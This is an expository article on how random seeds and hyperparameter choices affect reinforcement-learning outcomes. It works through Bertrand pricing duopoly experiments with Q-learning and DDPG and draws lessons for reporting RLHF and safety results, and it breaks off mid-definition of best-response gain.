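# Hyperparameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning: what Bertrand pricing experiments imply for reporting safety results

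## Bertrand pricing, reinforcement learning and why runs differ

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards actions that have scored well. Companies use it to train language models to give answers that people prefer, and economists use it to study how automated sellers might set prices. Before training starts, the experimenter chooses values for quantities called hyperparameters, such as how far each new experience moves the program's estimates. A *setting* is one complete choice of these values. The program also uses random numbers to set its starting point and to try out actions, and the *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator. A *run* is one complete training with one setting and one seed.

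Two training runs that differ only in their random seed or their settings can produce programs that behave differently, yet a published result may rest on a single run. What must a report say about the seeds and settings behind its result? This matters for safety claims, because someone who reads that a training method produced a well-behaved model will want to know whether it would do so again. Pricing experiments are a convenient starting point because an economist can choose a market simple enough to solve on paper, train programs to set prices in it, and count how many runs end at the solution.

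### Two markets with a known answer

Bertrand competition is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. Two firms sell identical goods and set their prices at the same time. Buyers go to the cheaper firm and split evenly if the prices are equal. *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Find Nash Equilibria* (Graf, Zobernig and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each firm can make 50 units at a cost of 20 each and buyers want 50 units in total, so either firm could serve the whole market alone.

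If both firms charge 30, each sells 25 units and earns 250. A firm that charges 29 instead sells all 50 units and earns 450. Its rival then does better at 28, and the undercutting continues until both firms charge 20. Neither gains by changing its price from there, because it would sell at a loss if it went lower and sell nothing if it went higher. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, and the only one in this market is for both firms to charge 20. This result requires each firm to have enough capacity to serve every customer, since otherwise some would be left to its more expensive rival. It also requires prices that can vary continuously. If firms can charge only whole numbers, both charging 21 is an equilibrium too, because a firm that cut its price to 20 would make no profit.

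The second market drops the assumption of identical goods. Buyers now have varied tastes, and a small price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers. Under logit demand, the standard formula for this, firm 1's share of the buyers is

$$s_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, $a$ is the quality of the goods, and $\mu$ measures how different buyers find them. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero the goods become perfect substitutes and the undercutting argument returns. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose $a = 2$, $\mu = 1/4$ and a unit cost of 1, and several later studies have kept those numbers.

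Each firm's profit is its margin times its share, $(p - c)s$, with $c$ for the unit cost. A firm raises its price until the extra margin no longer makes up for the lost customers. As the derivation in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) shows, setting the derivative of profit to zero gives

$$p = c + \frac{\mu}{1 - s}.$$

In equilibrium the two firms charge the same price and have equal shares, so the equation gives a price of 1.473, with about 47 percent of buyers at each firm. A single owner of both firms would lose nothing when a customer switches from one product to the other, so the denominator becomes $1 - 2s$ and the price rises to 1.925. At that price, 27 percent of buyers purchase nothing. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) report profits per firm of 0.223 at the equilibrium price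 and 0.337 at the joint-monopoly price.

Both firms would prefer that they both charge 1.925, but in a single round each has a reason to undercut the other. If one firm charges 1.925, the other can raise its profit from 0.337 to about 0.41 by dropping its price to about 1.66. This increase of roughly 0.07 is its best-response gain, the extra profit a player could earn by switching to its best reply while the others stay fixed. When both firms charge 1.473, the gain is zero for each.

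### From a table of values to neural networks

A learning program in this market is not given any of these formulas. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, it chooses one of 15 prices each round. The chosen price is its *action*, and its profit for the round is the *reward*. It bases its choice on the *state*, which here consists of the two prices from the previous round, and its *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. The algorithm is Q-learning, which keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state and action, so 225 states and 15 prices make 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, written $Q(s,a)$, of the total profit that will follow from charging price $a$ in state $s$, with each round of delay reducing the value of profit by 5 percent.

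After every round the program corrects one cell:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $\delta$ is the discount factor of 0.95, and the last term is the best value in the table for the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new evidence. If a cell holds 4.0, the learning rate is 0.15, the profit is 0.3 and the best next value is 5.0, then the new evidence is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.0 = 5.05, and the cell moves to 4.16. A high learning rate lets a few odd rounds overwrite what the program had learned before, while a low one keeps it close to its arbitrary starting values for a long time. Even at a rate of 0.25, a cell's starting value still carries more than 30 percent of the weight after four corrections.

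A program that always chose the price with the highest value in the table would never learn about the others, so it has to explore. Calvano and colleagues have it pick a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, this probability is 37 percent after 100,000 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500,000. A rule that reduces random exploration during training is called a noise schedule, and its rate is one more number the experimenter picks.

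A table of values becomes impractical when there are many possible prices. If prices run from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01 and the state is both firms' last prices, the table needs about a trillion cells, and the program has to visit each of them many times. The usual remedy is to replace the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable weights that estimates values for states and actions the program has not encountered. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm that Graf and colleagues later used in a price duopoly. DDPG uses two networks. The *critic* replaces the table, taking a state and an action and returning an estimated value. Searching a continuous range of prices for the action with the highest value would be slow to repeat at every step, so a second network,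 the *actor*, takes the state and returns one action directly. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly.

Successive rounds resemble one another, which destabilizes the training of neural networks, so DDPG stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and draws random samples from it for each update. When the buffer is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. Because the actor always returns the same action for the same state, the experimenter adds random noise to its output and usually reduces the noise over time. DDPG's hyperparameters include separate learning rates for the actor and critic, the buffer size, the noise schedule and the dimensions of the networks.

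Q-learning reaches the best policy when a single learner stores its values in a table and the rules of its environment stay the same, provided that it keeps trying every action and its exploration fades away. That guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, as Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge. In their car-racing experiments, for example, some copies of the program learned to complete a circuit, while others never learned to drive sensibly.

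### When the rival is learning too

A pricing duopoly breaks another condition of the guarantee. The rules of the market stay the same, but each program's profit also depends on the other program, which keeps changing its behaviour. In the logit market, a firm that keeps its price at 1.70 earns about 0.40 while its rival charges 1.90, but about 0.20 after the rival cuts its price to 1.50. Computer scientists call such a problem non-stationary. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, explains that the single-learner proofs fail here because they require the reward and next state to depend only on the current state and the learner's own action.

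Non-stationarity also gives the hyperparameters a second role. A large replay buffer supplies varied samples, but in a duopoly many of them record profits earned against a rival that has since changed its policy. One firm's exploration also adds noise to the other firm's data. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs settled down only once experimentation had nearly ended, which took an average of 850,000 rounds at a setting in the middle of the range they tested.

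Theory offers little help in predicting where such a process ends. Learning in games can cycle, diverge or become chaotic, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report that little is known about which versions of Bertrand competition rule this out. Still, most pairings reached competitive prices when Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination in a market with identical goods. They ran ten seeds per pair, and after ten million rounds 25 of the 28 pairings had ended in the competitive region. In one of the exceptions, two copies of an algorithm called UCB, which favours options that might still turn out well, kept prices close to the ceiling. Each algorithm ran with only one fixed setting, though, so the experiment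 doesn't show what would have happened with other learning rates or noise schedules.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made reinforcement learning central to language models, usually has a single learner but a less certain reward. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual formula, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with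 high scores, often using an algorithm called PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. The weight of that penalty and the learning rates of both networks are hyperparameters.

### Seeds, settings and test questions

A reported number can come out differently on another occasion for three reasons, and a single margin of error usually covers only one of them.

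The seed is the easiest source of variation to isolate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with the same hyperparameters but different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five and averaged, the learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. If the groups had been labelled as two different algorithms, the result would have looked like evidence that one was better. Repeating the seed can remove the spread entirely if everything else in the computation is repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a simulator designed to be repeatable. On a hovering task, five runs with one seed gave identical learning curves, while five runs with different seeds spread widely. Large systems seldom repeat so exactly. *LODESTAR* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among a language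 model's answers, reports that retraining with the same seed moved the mean score by 0.0010, because of such things as the order of arithmetic operations and the division of work among machines. Changing the seed that groups and orders the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054.

How much the seed matters depends on the outcome measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a large language model that differed only in the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across the runs, more than any change of data or recipe had produced in the same project. But in all three runs the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended. A single run would therefore have been a reliable guide to the language but not to the accuracy.

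Hyperparameter settings differ from other sources of variation between runs because experimenters choose them, rather than drawing a learning rate, for example, from a known distribution. An average over settings therefore means little unless the report lists the settings included. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with particular hyperparameters, performance may collapse in the middle or at the end of training. If an experimenter tries twenty settings and publishes the best, a second laboratory that searches differently might choose another.

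The third source is the choice of test questions, which is independent of training. The finished model is tested on a finite sample of questions, and another sample would have given a different score. For a model that gets half of all possible questions right, a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that varying the training seed does not reveal this error, since every run then faces the same questions. Adding questions does not show how another training run would have turned out, either. Most papers leave readers to work this out, but *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which reports one training run per configuration, with seed 42, states that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs."

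### What a calculated equilibrium adds

Repeated runs show whether the outcomes agree, but checking whether they are right requires a standard that does not come from the training. In a price duopoly, that standard is the equilibrium price of 1.473, which anyone can compute from the cost, the quality and the value of $\mu$ without training anything. Graf and colleagues chose a solvable market because they wanted an absolute measure of success, and a comparison with other algorithms would have given only a relative one. They could then count, for each setting, how many runs ended at the theoretical equilibrium.

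In the logit market of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), 100 baseline runs ended at an average price of 1.646. That figure is uninformative on its own, though a small spread around it would probably reassure most readers. Comparing it with the calculated prices shows that the programs stopped, on average, 38 percent of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint monopoly price. Making this comparison for each run separately is even more useful, because an average of 1.646 could come from 100 runs near that price or from 50 runs at the equilibrium and 50 near 1.82.

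The standard of 1.473 is the equilibrium price for a single round. Firms that meet repeatedly can sustain higher prices if each expects the other to punish a price cut, which is how Calvano and colleagues explain the high prices in their experiments. A run that ends above 1.473 has therefore not necessarily failed to learn.

RLHF has no benchmark comparable to the Bertrand-Nash price of 1.473. We can infer what people would prefer across all possible answers only from the comparisons they have made, and the reward model also depends on its own training settings and seed. Ten RLHF runs that use the same reward model may agree closely because they all learned the same mistake from it.

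## A full hyperparameter sweep in a price duopoly

Graf and colleagues tested how far DDPG's success in a price duopoly depends on its hyperparameters. They trained competing agents several thousand times, varying the learning rates, the scaling of data inside the networks, the replay buffer, the noise schedule and the number of firms, and counted how often the agents ended at an equilibrium that can be worked out by hand. They were interested in electricity auctions, where one firm often cannot meet all the demand, so most runs used a market where undercutting doesn't drive the price down to cost.

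### The market and its equilibria

Two firms can each produce up to 50 units at a cost of 20 per unit. Buyers want 70 units whatever the price, and neither firm may ask for more than 100 per unit. Each firm submits a price to an auctioneer, who buys from the cheaper firm first, buys the remainder from the other, and pays both firms the higher price. The cheaper firm therefore sells 50 units and the other sells 20. If the prices are equal, each firm sells 35.

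Equal offers are never an equilibrium. If both firms ask for 60, each earns 35 × 40 = 1,400, and either could earn 50 × 40 = 2,000 by lowering its offer slightly. If both ask for 20, each earns nothing, and either could earn 1,600 by raising its offer to 100, because the auctioneer still needs 20 units from it.

So one firm has to be dearer than the other. That firm sells 20 units at its own price, which means that it earns more the more it asks, and the best it can do in this role is to ask for 100 and earn 20 × 80 = 1,600. Its alternative is to undercut its rival. If the rival's offer is $p_L$, undercutting turns $p_L$ into the dearer of the two offers, and the firm sells 50 units at that price. Staying at 100 is the better choice only if

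$$50\,(p_L - 20) \le 20\,(100 - 20),$$

which rearranges to

$$p_L \le \frac{(100-20)(70-50)}{50} + 20 = 52.$$

The cheaper firm has no reason to change its offer either. It sells 50 units at 100 and earns 4,000, whereas matching its rival's offer would cut its profit to 2,800. In equilibrium, therefore, one firm offers exactly 100 and the other offers 52 or less.

Buyers pay 100 at each of these equilibria, five times the cost of production, even though the firms do not collude. While its rival stays at 100, the cheaper firm's exact offer does not affect either firm's profit, so it gets the same reward for offering 50 as for offering 5. The market also does not determine which firm gets the role worth 4,000 and which gets the role worth 1,600. In the experiments, each firm got the better role about half the time, depending on the seed, the early exploration and the learning rate.

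Agents in this market can also submit negative offers, down to −100. The cheaper firm can offer anything from −100 to 52 in equilibrium, about three quarters of the permitted range. Its offer can therefore easily be compatible with equilibrium, which matters because some agents make offers at the ends of the range.

### When a run counts as converged

Graf and colleagues took almost all of their starting values from the original DDPG design by Lillicrap and colleagues, who had tuned it for simulated robots and cars. The actor's learning rate was 0.0001 and the critic's was 0.001. The buffer held up to 50,000 rounds, and each update drew 128 of them at random. A run in the capacity-limited market lasted 15,000 rounds, so the buffer never filled and the agents kept sampling from their whole history, including the random offers at the beginning.

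In one well-tuned run, the two agents spent about 2,000 rounds exploring the price range and another 2,000 undercutting each other. They then drifted towards an equilibrium, tried some alternatives between rounds 7,000 and 9,000, and stayed put after that.

Training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the agents had settled. The researchers then compared the average of the last 5,000 actions with the calculated equilibrium. A run met their convergence criterion if the average differed from the equilibrium by no more than two standard deviations of the minimal noise, the low level of random exploration that remains after the noise has finished decaying. Some tolerance is necessary because even an agent with exactly the right policy submits slightly scattered offers. But the published list of hyperparameters gives the starting noise and its decay but not the minimum, so readers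 have to look in the code to find the tolerance in units of price.

### Learning rates

The largest sweep covered the two learning rates. Graf and colleagues tested 13 values of each, between 0.00001 and 0.01, and ran each of the 169 pairs ten times. The agents in these runs received no information about past prices. Graf and colleagues then repeated the grid, changing only the agents' state to include both firms' offers from the previous round. The two grids took 3,380 runs in total.

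Most of the reliable pairs had an actor learning rate below 0.0025 and a critic learning rate above 0.0025. Results were poor when both rates were very high or very low, and equal rates did worse than pairs in which the critic learned faster. A plausible reason is that when the actor updates faster than the critic can correct its errors, the actor learns from those errors.

The critic's learning rate could vary widely without much harm, but results were sensitive to the actor's. Performance fell surprisingly sharply between an actor rate of 0.001, where many pairs converged, and 0.0025, above which results were consistently bad. These appear to be neighbouring values on the grid, so the drop could occur anywhere between them and might be even more abrupt than it looks. An experimenter who tried only 0.0001 and 0.001 would have concluded that the actor's learning rate hardly matters.

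Adding the previous offers to the state shrank the region of reliable pairs, although it gave the agents more information and added only two numbers to their input. Some pairs still converged in all ten runs in both grids. With ten runs per pair, "above 90 percent" means ten out of ten, and a pair with a true convergence rate of 80 percent would converge in all ten about once in nine attempts.

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues matched an agent that had this information against one that did not. They trained 100 such pairs at each of four levels of initial noise. At the lowest level, the better-informed agent more often earned less than its opponent. Stronger exploration offset the disadvantage. The researchers offer no firm explanation, but the result shows that adding information to the state is not always safe.

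### Agents stuck at the edge of the price range

The convergence results probably overstate how well the agents learned in one corner of the learning-rate grid. A modest share of runs met the convergence criterion with the highest actor rates, around 0.01, and critic rates near 0.00001. In these runs, the cheaper firm's offers were close to the bottom of the range. Graf and colleagues suspected that the agents were "being stuck" there and found it "not entirely clear" whether they had learned the equilibrium. They treated this corner as less desirable than the rest of the reliable region.

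Meeting the equilibrium condition does not show that the agents learned anything. A firm at 100 facing a firm at −100 is a Nash equilibrium of this market, however the two got there. If two agents learned nothing and each ended up at a randomly chosen end of the range, they would land on opposite ends in half of all runs, and all of those runs would count as converged.

The design of the actor makes this kind of sticking easy. Its last layer applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, and the program then rescales the result to a price. The curve is almost flat near both ends, so once a few large updates have pushed the actor there, the signal that should correct it nearly vanishes and further updates barely move the price. Failed runs elsewhere on the grid are consistent with this explanation, since they typically ended with both firms pricing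 near 100. Each firm could then have gained about 1,200 by undercutting the other, but neither did. Buyers would also have paid roughly 100 at an equilibrium, so the average market price would not have revealed the failure.

*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026), a later paper on electricity auctions, describes a related problem at boundaries. It examines what happens when a network produces an inadmissible bid and the program clips it to the nearest admissible one. If the limit is 100, raw outputs of 110 and 150 both become bids of 100. The training algorithm adjusts the raw output as though the difference affected the market, and learning can settle at a point that is not optimal. Xu and colleagues call this spurious convergence. They instead have the network produce positive increments, which the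 program adds up into a bid that is always admissible. The hyperbolic tangent keeps different outputs distinct, but near the ends of its range the practical effect is similar to clipping.

Agents can also get stuck at an edge that is not an equilibrium. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Auctions*, Craizer, Hermann and Silva trained a multi-agent version of DDPG in several kinds of auction, including the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets the item. With three bidders, some runs reached the known equilibrium. In others, one agent bid zero however much it valued the item. If the other two play the two-bidder equilibrium, each bids half the square of its value, which is never more than 0.5 when values run from 0 to 1. The agent bidding zero could then win for certain by bidding 0.5, and would gain 0.5 whenever its value was 1. Its best-response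 gain is therefore positive, and checking that gain would reveal the problem. The same check would not flag two agents stuck at opposite ends of the price range in Graf and colleagues' market, because the gain there is zero.

It would help to test whether the agents in that market respond to incentives at all, which the sweep did not do. An experimenter could change the price cap or the cost after training, continue for a while, and see whether the offers follow.

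### Normalization and the choice among equilibria

Neural networks often train better when the numbers passing through them stay within a similar range. *Batch normalization* rescales each feature using its values across the examples in an update, while *layer normalization* rescales the features of each example using only that example's values. Graf and colleagues ran both methods and an unnormalized version 100 times each, with and without the previous offers in the state. The approximate convergence rates were as follows.

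| Method | Without previous offers | With previous offers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 100% | 98% |
| No normalization | 99% | 93% |
| Batch normalization | 77% | 92% |

An experimenter who compared the normalization methods only without previous offers would discard batch normalization. With previous offers, batch normalization does about as well as no normalization, since a difference of one run in a hundred is not meaningful. The effect of one hyperparameter therefore depends on the value of another, and a sweep that changes one hyperparameter at a time from a single starting point can miss this.

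These percentages come from the distribution of the cheaper firm's offers at a threshold of 52, so they cover only half of the equilibrium condition. The other firm must also offer 100. A run in which the cheaper firm offered 40 and the other firm 90 would meet the threshold without being in equilibrium.

Normalization also changed which offer below 52 the cheaper firm settled on. With the previous offers in the state, batch normalization and no normalization had almost the same convergence rate, but batch normalization spread the offers much more evenly over the range. This can happen because the cheaper firm's reward is the same at every offer below 52, so the details of the training procedure determine which one it settles on. A convergence rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. That matters little in this market, where they all have the same prices and profits, but in a market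 whose equilibria differ in price, two settings with equal convergence rates could lead to quite different predictions.

The path to equilibrium also differed. Graf and colleagues measured competitiveness by counting how often the firms swapped places as the cheaper one from one round to the next. Unnormalized agents competed the most. Layer normalization, which had the best convergence rates, reduced competition considerably and produced rather static behaviour. Batch-normalized agents competed least of all without the previous offers, but nearly as much as unnormalized agents with them. The researchers conclude that the normalization method is a modelling choice as well as a technical one, because it builds an assumption about the firms' behaviour into the simulation. An economist using such agents to predict how fiercely real firms would compete could get different answers from two settings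 that both pass the equilibrium test.

### The replay buffer and the noise schedule

For the remaining sweeps, Graf and colleagues lowered demand to 50, which restores ordinary Bertrand competition with a single equilibrium at a price of 20. This market is simpler in theory, but the agents took much longer to reach equilibrium. Some runs took around 100,000 rounds, while well-tuned runs in the capacity-limited market seldom took more than 20,000.

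The size of the replay buffer made most of the difference:

| Rounds held in the buffer | Result |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | more than 100,000 rounds to reach equilibrium |
| 5,000 | about 50,000 rounds |
| 500 | about 20,000 rounds |
| 256 or 129 | offers fell quickly towards 20 but did not reliably stay there |

A large buffer slows the undercutting because it is full of rounds from when prices were higher. Suppose the rival's price has fallen steadily from 60 to 30 and the buffer holds the whole descent. An offer of 29 would have won every stored round and earned 450 each time. An offer of 40 would have won only two thirds of them, but at a profit of 1,000, for an average of about 667. The offer of 40 is therefore better on the buffer's data, but it sells nothing against the rival's current price of 30. If the buffer holds only the last tenth of the descent, from 33 to 30, the best offer is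 just below 30 and the undercutting continues. Real training is messier because the critic learns from the offers its agent actually made and interpolates the rest. With the previous offers in the state, the critic could in principle distinguish old rounds from new ones, but Graf and colleagues found the same pattern with and without them.

The smallest buffers have the opposite problem. Once both firms have been charging about 20 for a few hundred rounds, a buffer of 129 or 256 rounds contains almost nothing else. The rounds in which a higher offer sold nothing have dropped out, so the critic no longer trains on evidence that leaving the equilibrium is unprofitable. Its estimates for other prices can then drift, and the agent starts to charge other prices. A buffer of 129 rounds also defeats the purpose of random sampling, because each update draws 128 rounds and successive updates therefore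 use nearly the same data.

The times in the table need some caution because Graf and colleagues made ten runs for each of the three larger buffers and plotted only the fastest. The order of the three is probably right, since the gaps are large and the researchers describe the same trend in words. But the fastest of ten runs doesn't show how long a typical run takes, or whether some never finish. If 500-round buffers had produced one run of 20,000 rounds and nine of 80,000, the plot would look the same, and someone who used it to decide how long to train would stop most runs too early.

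The noise schedule multiplies the size of the random exploration by a fixed factor after each round. At a factor of 0.9, the noise falls below 1 percent of its starting level after 44 rounds, and the agents settle before exploring much of the market. At 0.99999, the noise is still at 37 percent after 100,000 rounds, and the offers remain random. The agents reached equilibrium fastest at 0.999, which takes about 4,600 rounds to reduce the noise to 1 percent. Graf and colleagues illustrate the schedules with individual runs and give no convergence rates, so the sweep identifies the extremes to avoid but provides little evidence of how sharply performance changes between them. Their list of hyperparameters also gives the decay rate as 0.001, presumably meaning that the noise shrinks by that fraction each round. Using 0.001 as the multiplier would end exploration almost immediately.

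### More than two firms

Graf and colleagues also increased the number of firms, keeping each large enough to supply the whole market, and trained for 100,000 rounds. All 100 runs with two firms converged, as did 95 of 100 with three. With five firms, 1 of 20 runs converged, and with seven, none of 20 did. Graf and colleagues do not report the buffer size used in these runs. It cannot have been the listed default of 50,000, because with that buffer even two firms had not fully settled after 100,000 rounds.

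Every added learner makes the problem more non-stationary, but the count of failed runs may exaggerate the difficulty. In the seven-firm runs, an average of five firms settled on their best response while two kept changing their offers. When at least two firms charge 20, any other firm sells nothing above that price and cannot make a profit by lowering its offer. Any offer above 20 is therefore a best response for that firm, and the market is at a Nash equilibrium even if some firms' offers never settle. Those firms also earn zero at every price above 20, so their rewards give them no signal to lower their prices. Some of the runs that count as failures may therefore have had the competitive price that theory predicts. The volatile firms would break the equilibrium only in rounds when they priced below cost.

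The two-firm result also held up reasonably well when the firms' costs differed. With one firm at a cost of 0 and the other at 20, theory predicts a price of 20, since the lower-cost firm can charge up to its rival's cost. Seventeen of 20 runs reached that price.

Craizer and colleagues also found that learning became harder with more agents in sealed-bid auctions, where they compared each agent's bids with the best bids from an exhaustive search. With values between 0 and 1, the largest error was 0.051 in a first-price auction with three bidders and 0.206 in a second-price auction with seven, though these auctions differ in their rules as well as their number of bidders. In all-pay auctions, more agents got stuck at zero as the number of bidders grew. Craizer, Hermann and Silva, in *Leveraging Transfer Learning to Improve Convergence in All-Pay Auctions*, reduced that problem by training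 two agents first and then adding one at a time, each copied from a trained agent. How agents are initialized can therefore also affect whether they reach equilibrium. They chose the learning rates and network sizes in preliminary experiments and used one setting throughout, so their results cannot be compared with Graf and colleagues' grid.

### What the 99 percent refers to

In the abstract of their journal article, Graf and colleagues report "convergence rates of up to 99%", a figure that comes from well-chosen settings. The same algorithm in the same market converged in about 77 percent of runs with batch normalization and no previous offers, and in few or no runs with a badly chosen actor learning rate. Readers therefore can't infer from the best setting in one market how DDPG would perform in a new market before anyone has tuned it.

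The high figure does not depend on an exhaustive search. The listed default learning rates came from robotics and driving tasks, and the unnormalized agents that apparently used them converged in about 99 of 100 runs without previous offers. The default critic rate of 0.001 lies outside the region that Graf and colleagues recommend, which suggests that the region is only a rough guide. Graf and colleagues also published the grids, including the bad settings, so readers can see how much the headline result leaves out.

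Several details in the article are inconsistent. The conclusion states that each setting had 100 runs, but the learning-rate grids used ten. The convergence rate for layer normalization with previous offers is given as both 99 and 98 percent, and the standard run length as both 15,000 and 20,000 rounds. Graf and colleagues describe the suspicious corner of the grid as having "very low actor learning rates such as 0.01", although 0.01 is the highest rate they tested. When comparing the two grids, they write that the agents with previous offers have more reliable pairs, but then conclude the opposite, which is what the grids show. None of these errors changes a main finding. The number of runs matters most, because a reader who relies on the figure of 100 would put far too much trust in a single cell of the grid.

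Readers can resolve some of these points by checking the code, which is public. It also fixes the seed, so anyone can repeat a given run. In the instructions for *Bidding-Learning*, ckrk recommends running the program again two or three times if the results look nonsensical, because "Sometimes you just get unlucky." This common advice is a sensible way to find out whether the program is broken. It is risky in research, because a researcher who reruns only the results that look wrong will remove the unlucky runs from the data and keep the lucky ones. Graf and colleagues avoided this in their main sweeps by fixing the number of runs in advance and counting the failures.

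The sweep also leaves most combinations untested. The article covers 169 pairs of learning rates, three normalization options, two kinds of state, five buffer sizes and at least five noise schedules. Testing every combination would require more than 25,000 settings, or over 250,000 runs at ten runs each. Graf and colleagues instead varied one or two hyperparameters at a time, and varied the buffer and the noise in a different market from the learning rates. The results therefore don't show, for example, whether a 500-round buffer would move the border in the actor's learning rate.

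### Markets without a solution on paper

Graf and colleagues hoped that reliable results in a solvable market would justify using DDPG in markets that nobody can solve by hand. Later studies of electricity auctions have moved to such markets without repeating the sweep, and have had to judge the outcome in other ways. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generating companies in a seven-node network with transmission limits. They argue that realistic market models rarely converge to the single-round equilibrium, and that this alone doesn't show whether the companies are colluding. High profits don't show it either, since the price in the capacity-limited duopoly is at the cap at every equilibrium.

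According to Xu and colleagues, most simulations of this kind take a levelling-off of the training curves as sufficient evidence and never measure the distance from equilibrium. The runs with both firms near 100 show why this is risky, since an agent that has stopped changing may still be missing a large profit. Xu and colleagues freeze all but one of the trained agents and train a new opponent to exploit them. In a simulated network with 39 nodes, the largest gain for any agent was 1.266 percent, and the average was about 0.20 percent. However, the new opponent is also trained by reinforcement learning with its own hyperparameters, so a poorly tuned one would find too small a gain and make the agents look closer to equilibrium than they are.

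## Deciding what counts as reaching equilibrium

Whether a result looks sensitive to hyperparameters depends partly on which outcome the experimenter measures. Graf and colleagues counted a run as converged if its average offers ended close enough to a calculated price. Calvano and colleagues recorded several outcomes for the same runs of Q-learning in the logit market. Profits barely change across their hyperparameter sweep, while the share of runs that end in a Nash equilibrium ranges from almost none to about four in five.

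### One sweep, several outcomes

Calvano and colleagues varied two hyperparameters, the learning rate $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ at which exploration fades. They took 100 equally spaced values of each, from 0.025 to 0.25 for $\alpha$ and up to 0.00002 for $\beta$, and made 1,000 runs for each pair of values. Over this range of $\beta$, the number of times random exploration visits each cell of a program's table varies from about 4, with the fastest fading, to about 450, with the slowest.

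A run ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all runs met the first condition, the test for convergence. A stable strategy can still be a poor one, because once exploration has faded, the programs stop updating the cells for situations that no longer arise, even if the values in them are inaccurate.

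To measure how far prices had risen above the competitive level, Calvano and colleagues defined the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after convergence, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the single-round equilibrium and $\pi^M$ is the profit under joint monopoly. With the baseline values of 0.223 and 0.337 for the last two, firms that earn 0.32 each have a profit gain of 0.85. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent everywhere on the grid. By this measure the two hyperparameters hardly matter.

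Profit gain is not very sensitive to price at the top of its range, because profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices, the profit gain is about 0.71. The bottom of the range is affected by the list of 15 permitted prices, which does not include the exact equilibrium price. Two firms that charge the next price up have a profit gain of about 0.12.

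Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each program was playing its best reply to the other. They held one program's final strategy fixed, worked out the other's best reply, and compared this with what that other program did in the situations that actually arose. They counted a run as a Nash equilibrium if both programs passed. The share of such runs was near zero where exploration faded quickly and about 80 percent where it faded slowly. At the setting they studied in most detail, with $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.000004$, it was 50.5 percent.

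By this second measure the hyperparameters matter a lot, but the programs that failed the check failed narrowly. Calvano and colleagues calculated the profit a program gave up by not playing its best reply, which they call the Q-loss. It was usually below 0.5 percent and never exceeded 1.2 percent on the grid. Often a program had picked a price next to the best one on the list. Counting exact equilibria treats such a program as a failure, so a small change in behaviour can produce a large change in the count.

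The outcomes also disagree within a single setting. At the one studied in detail, some pairs settled on constant prices and others went round in cycles:

| How the run ended | Share of runs | Average profit gain | Share in Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 64.3% | 0.860 | 67.2% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |

These groups would look much the same in a report that gave only profits. Across the whole grid, the correlation between profit gain and equilibrium play was just 0.12.

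### Best-response gain and exploitability

The Q-loss is one version of the best-response gain, which has a formal definition for any game. Let $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be player $i$'s expected total payoff when it uses policy $\pi_i$ and the other players use $\pi_{-i}$. Its gain is

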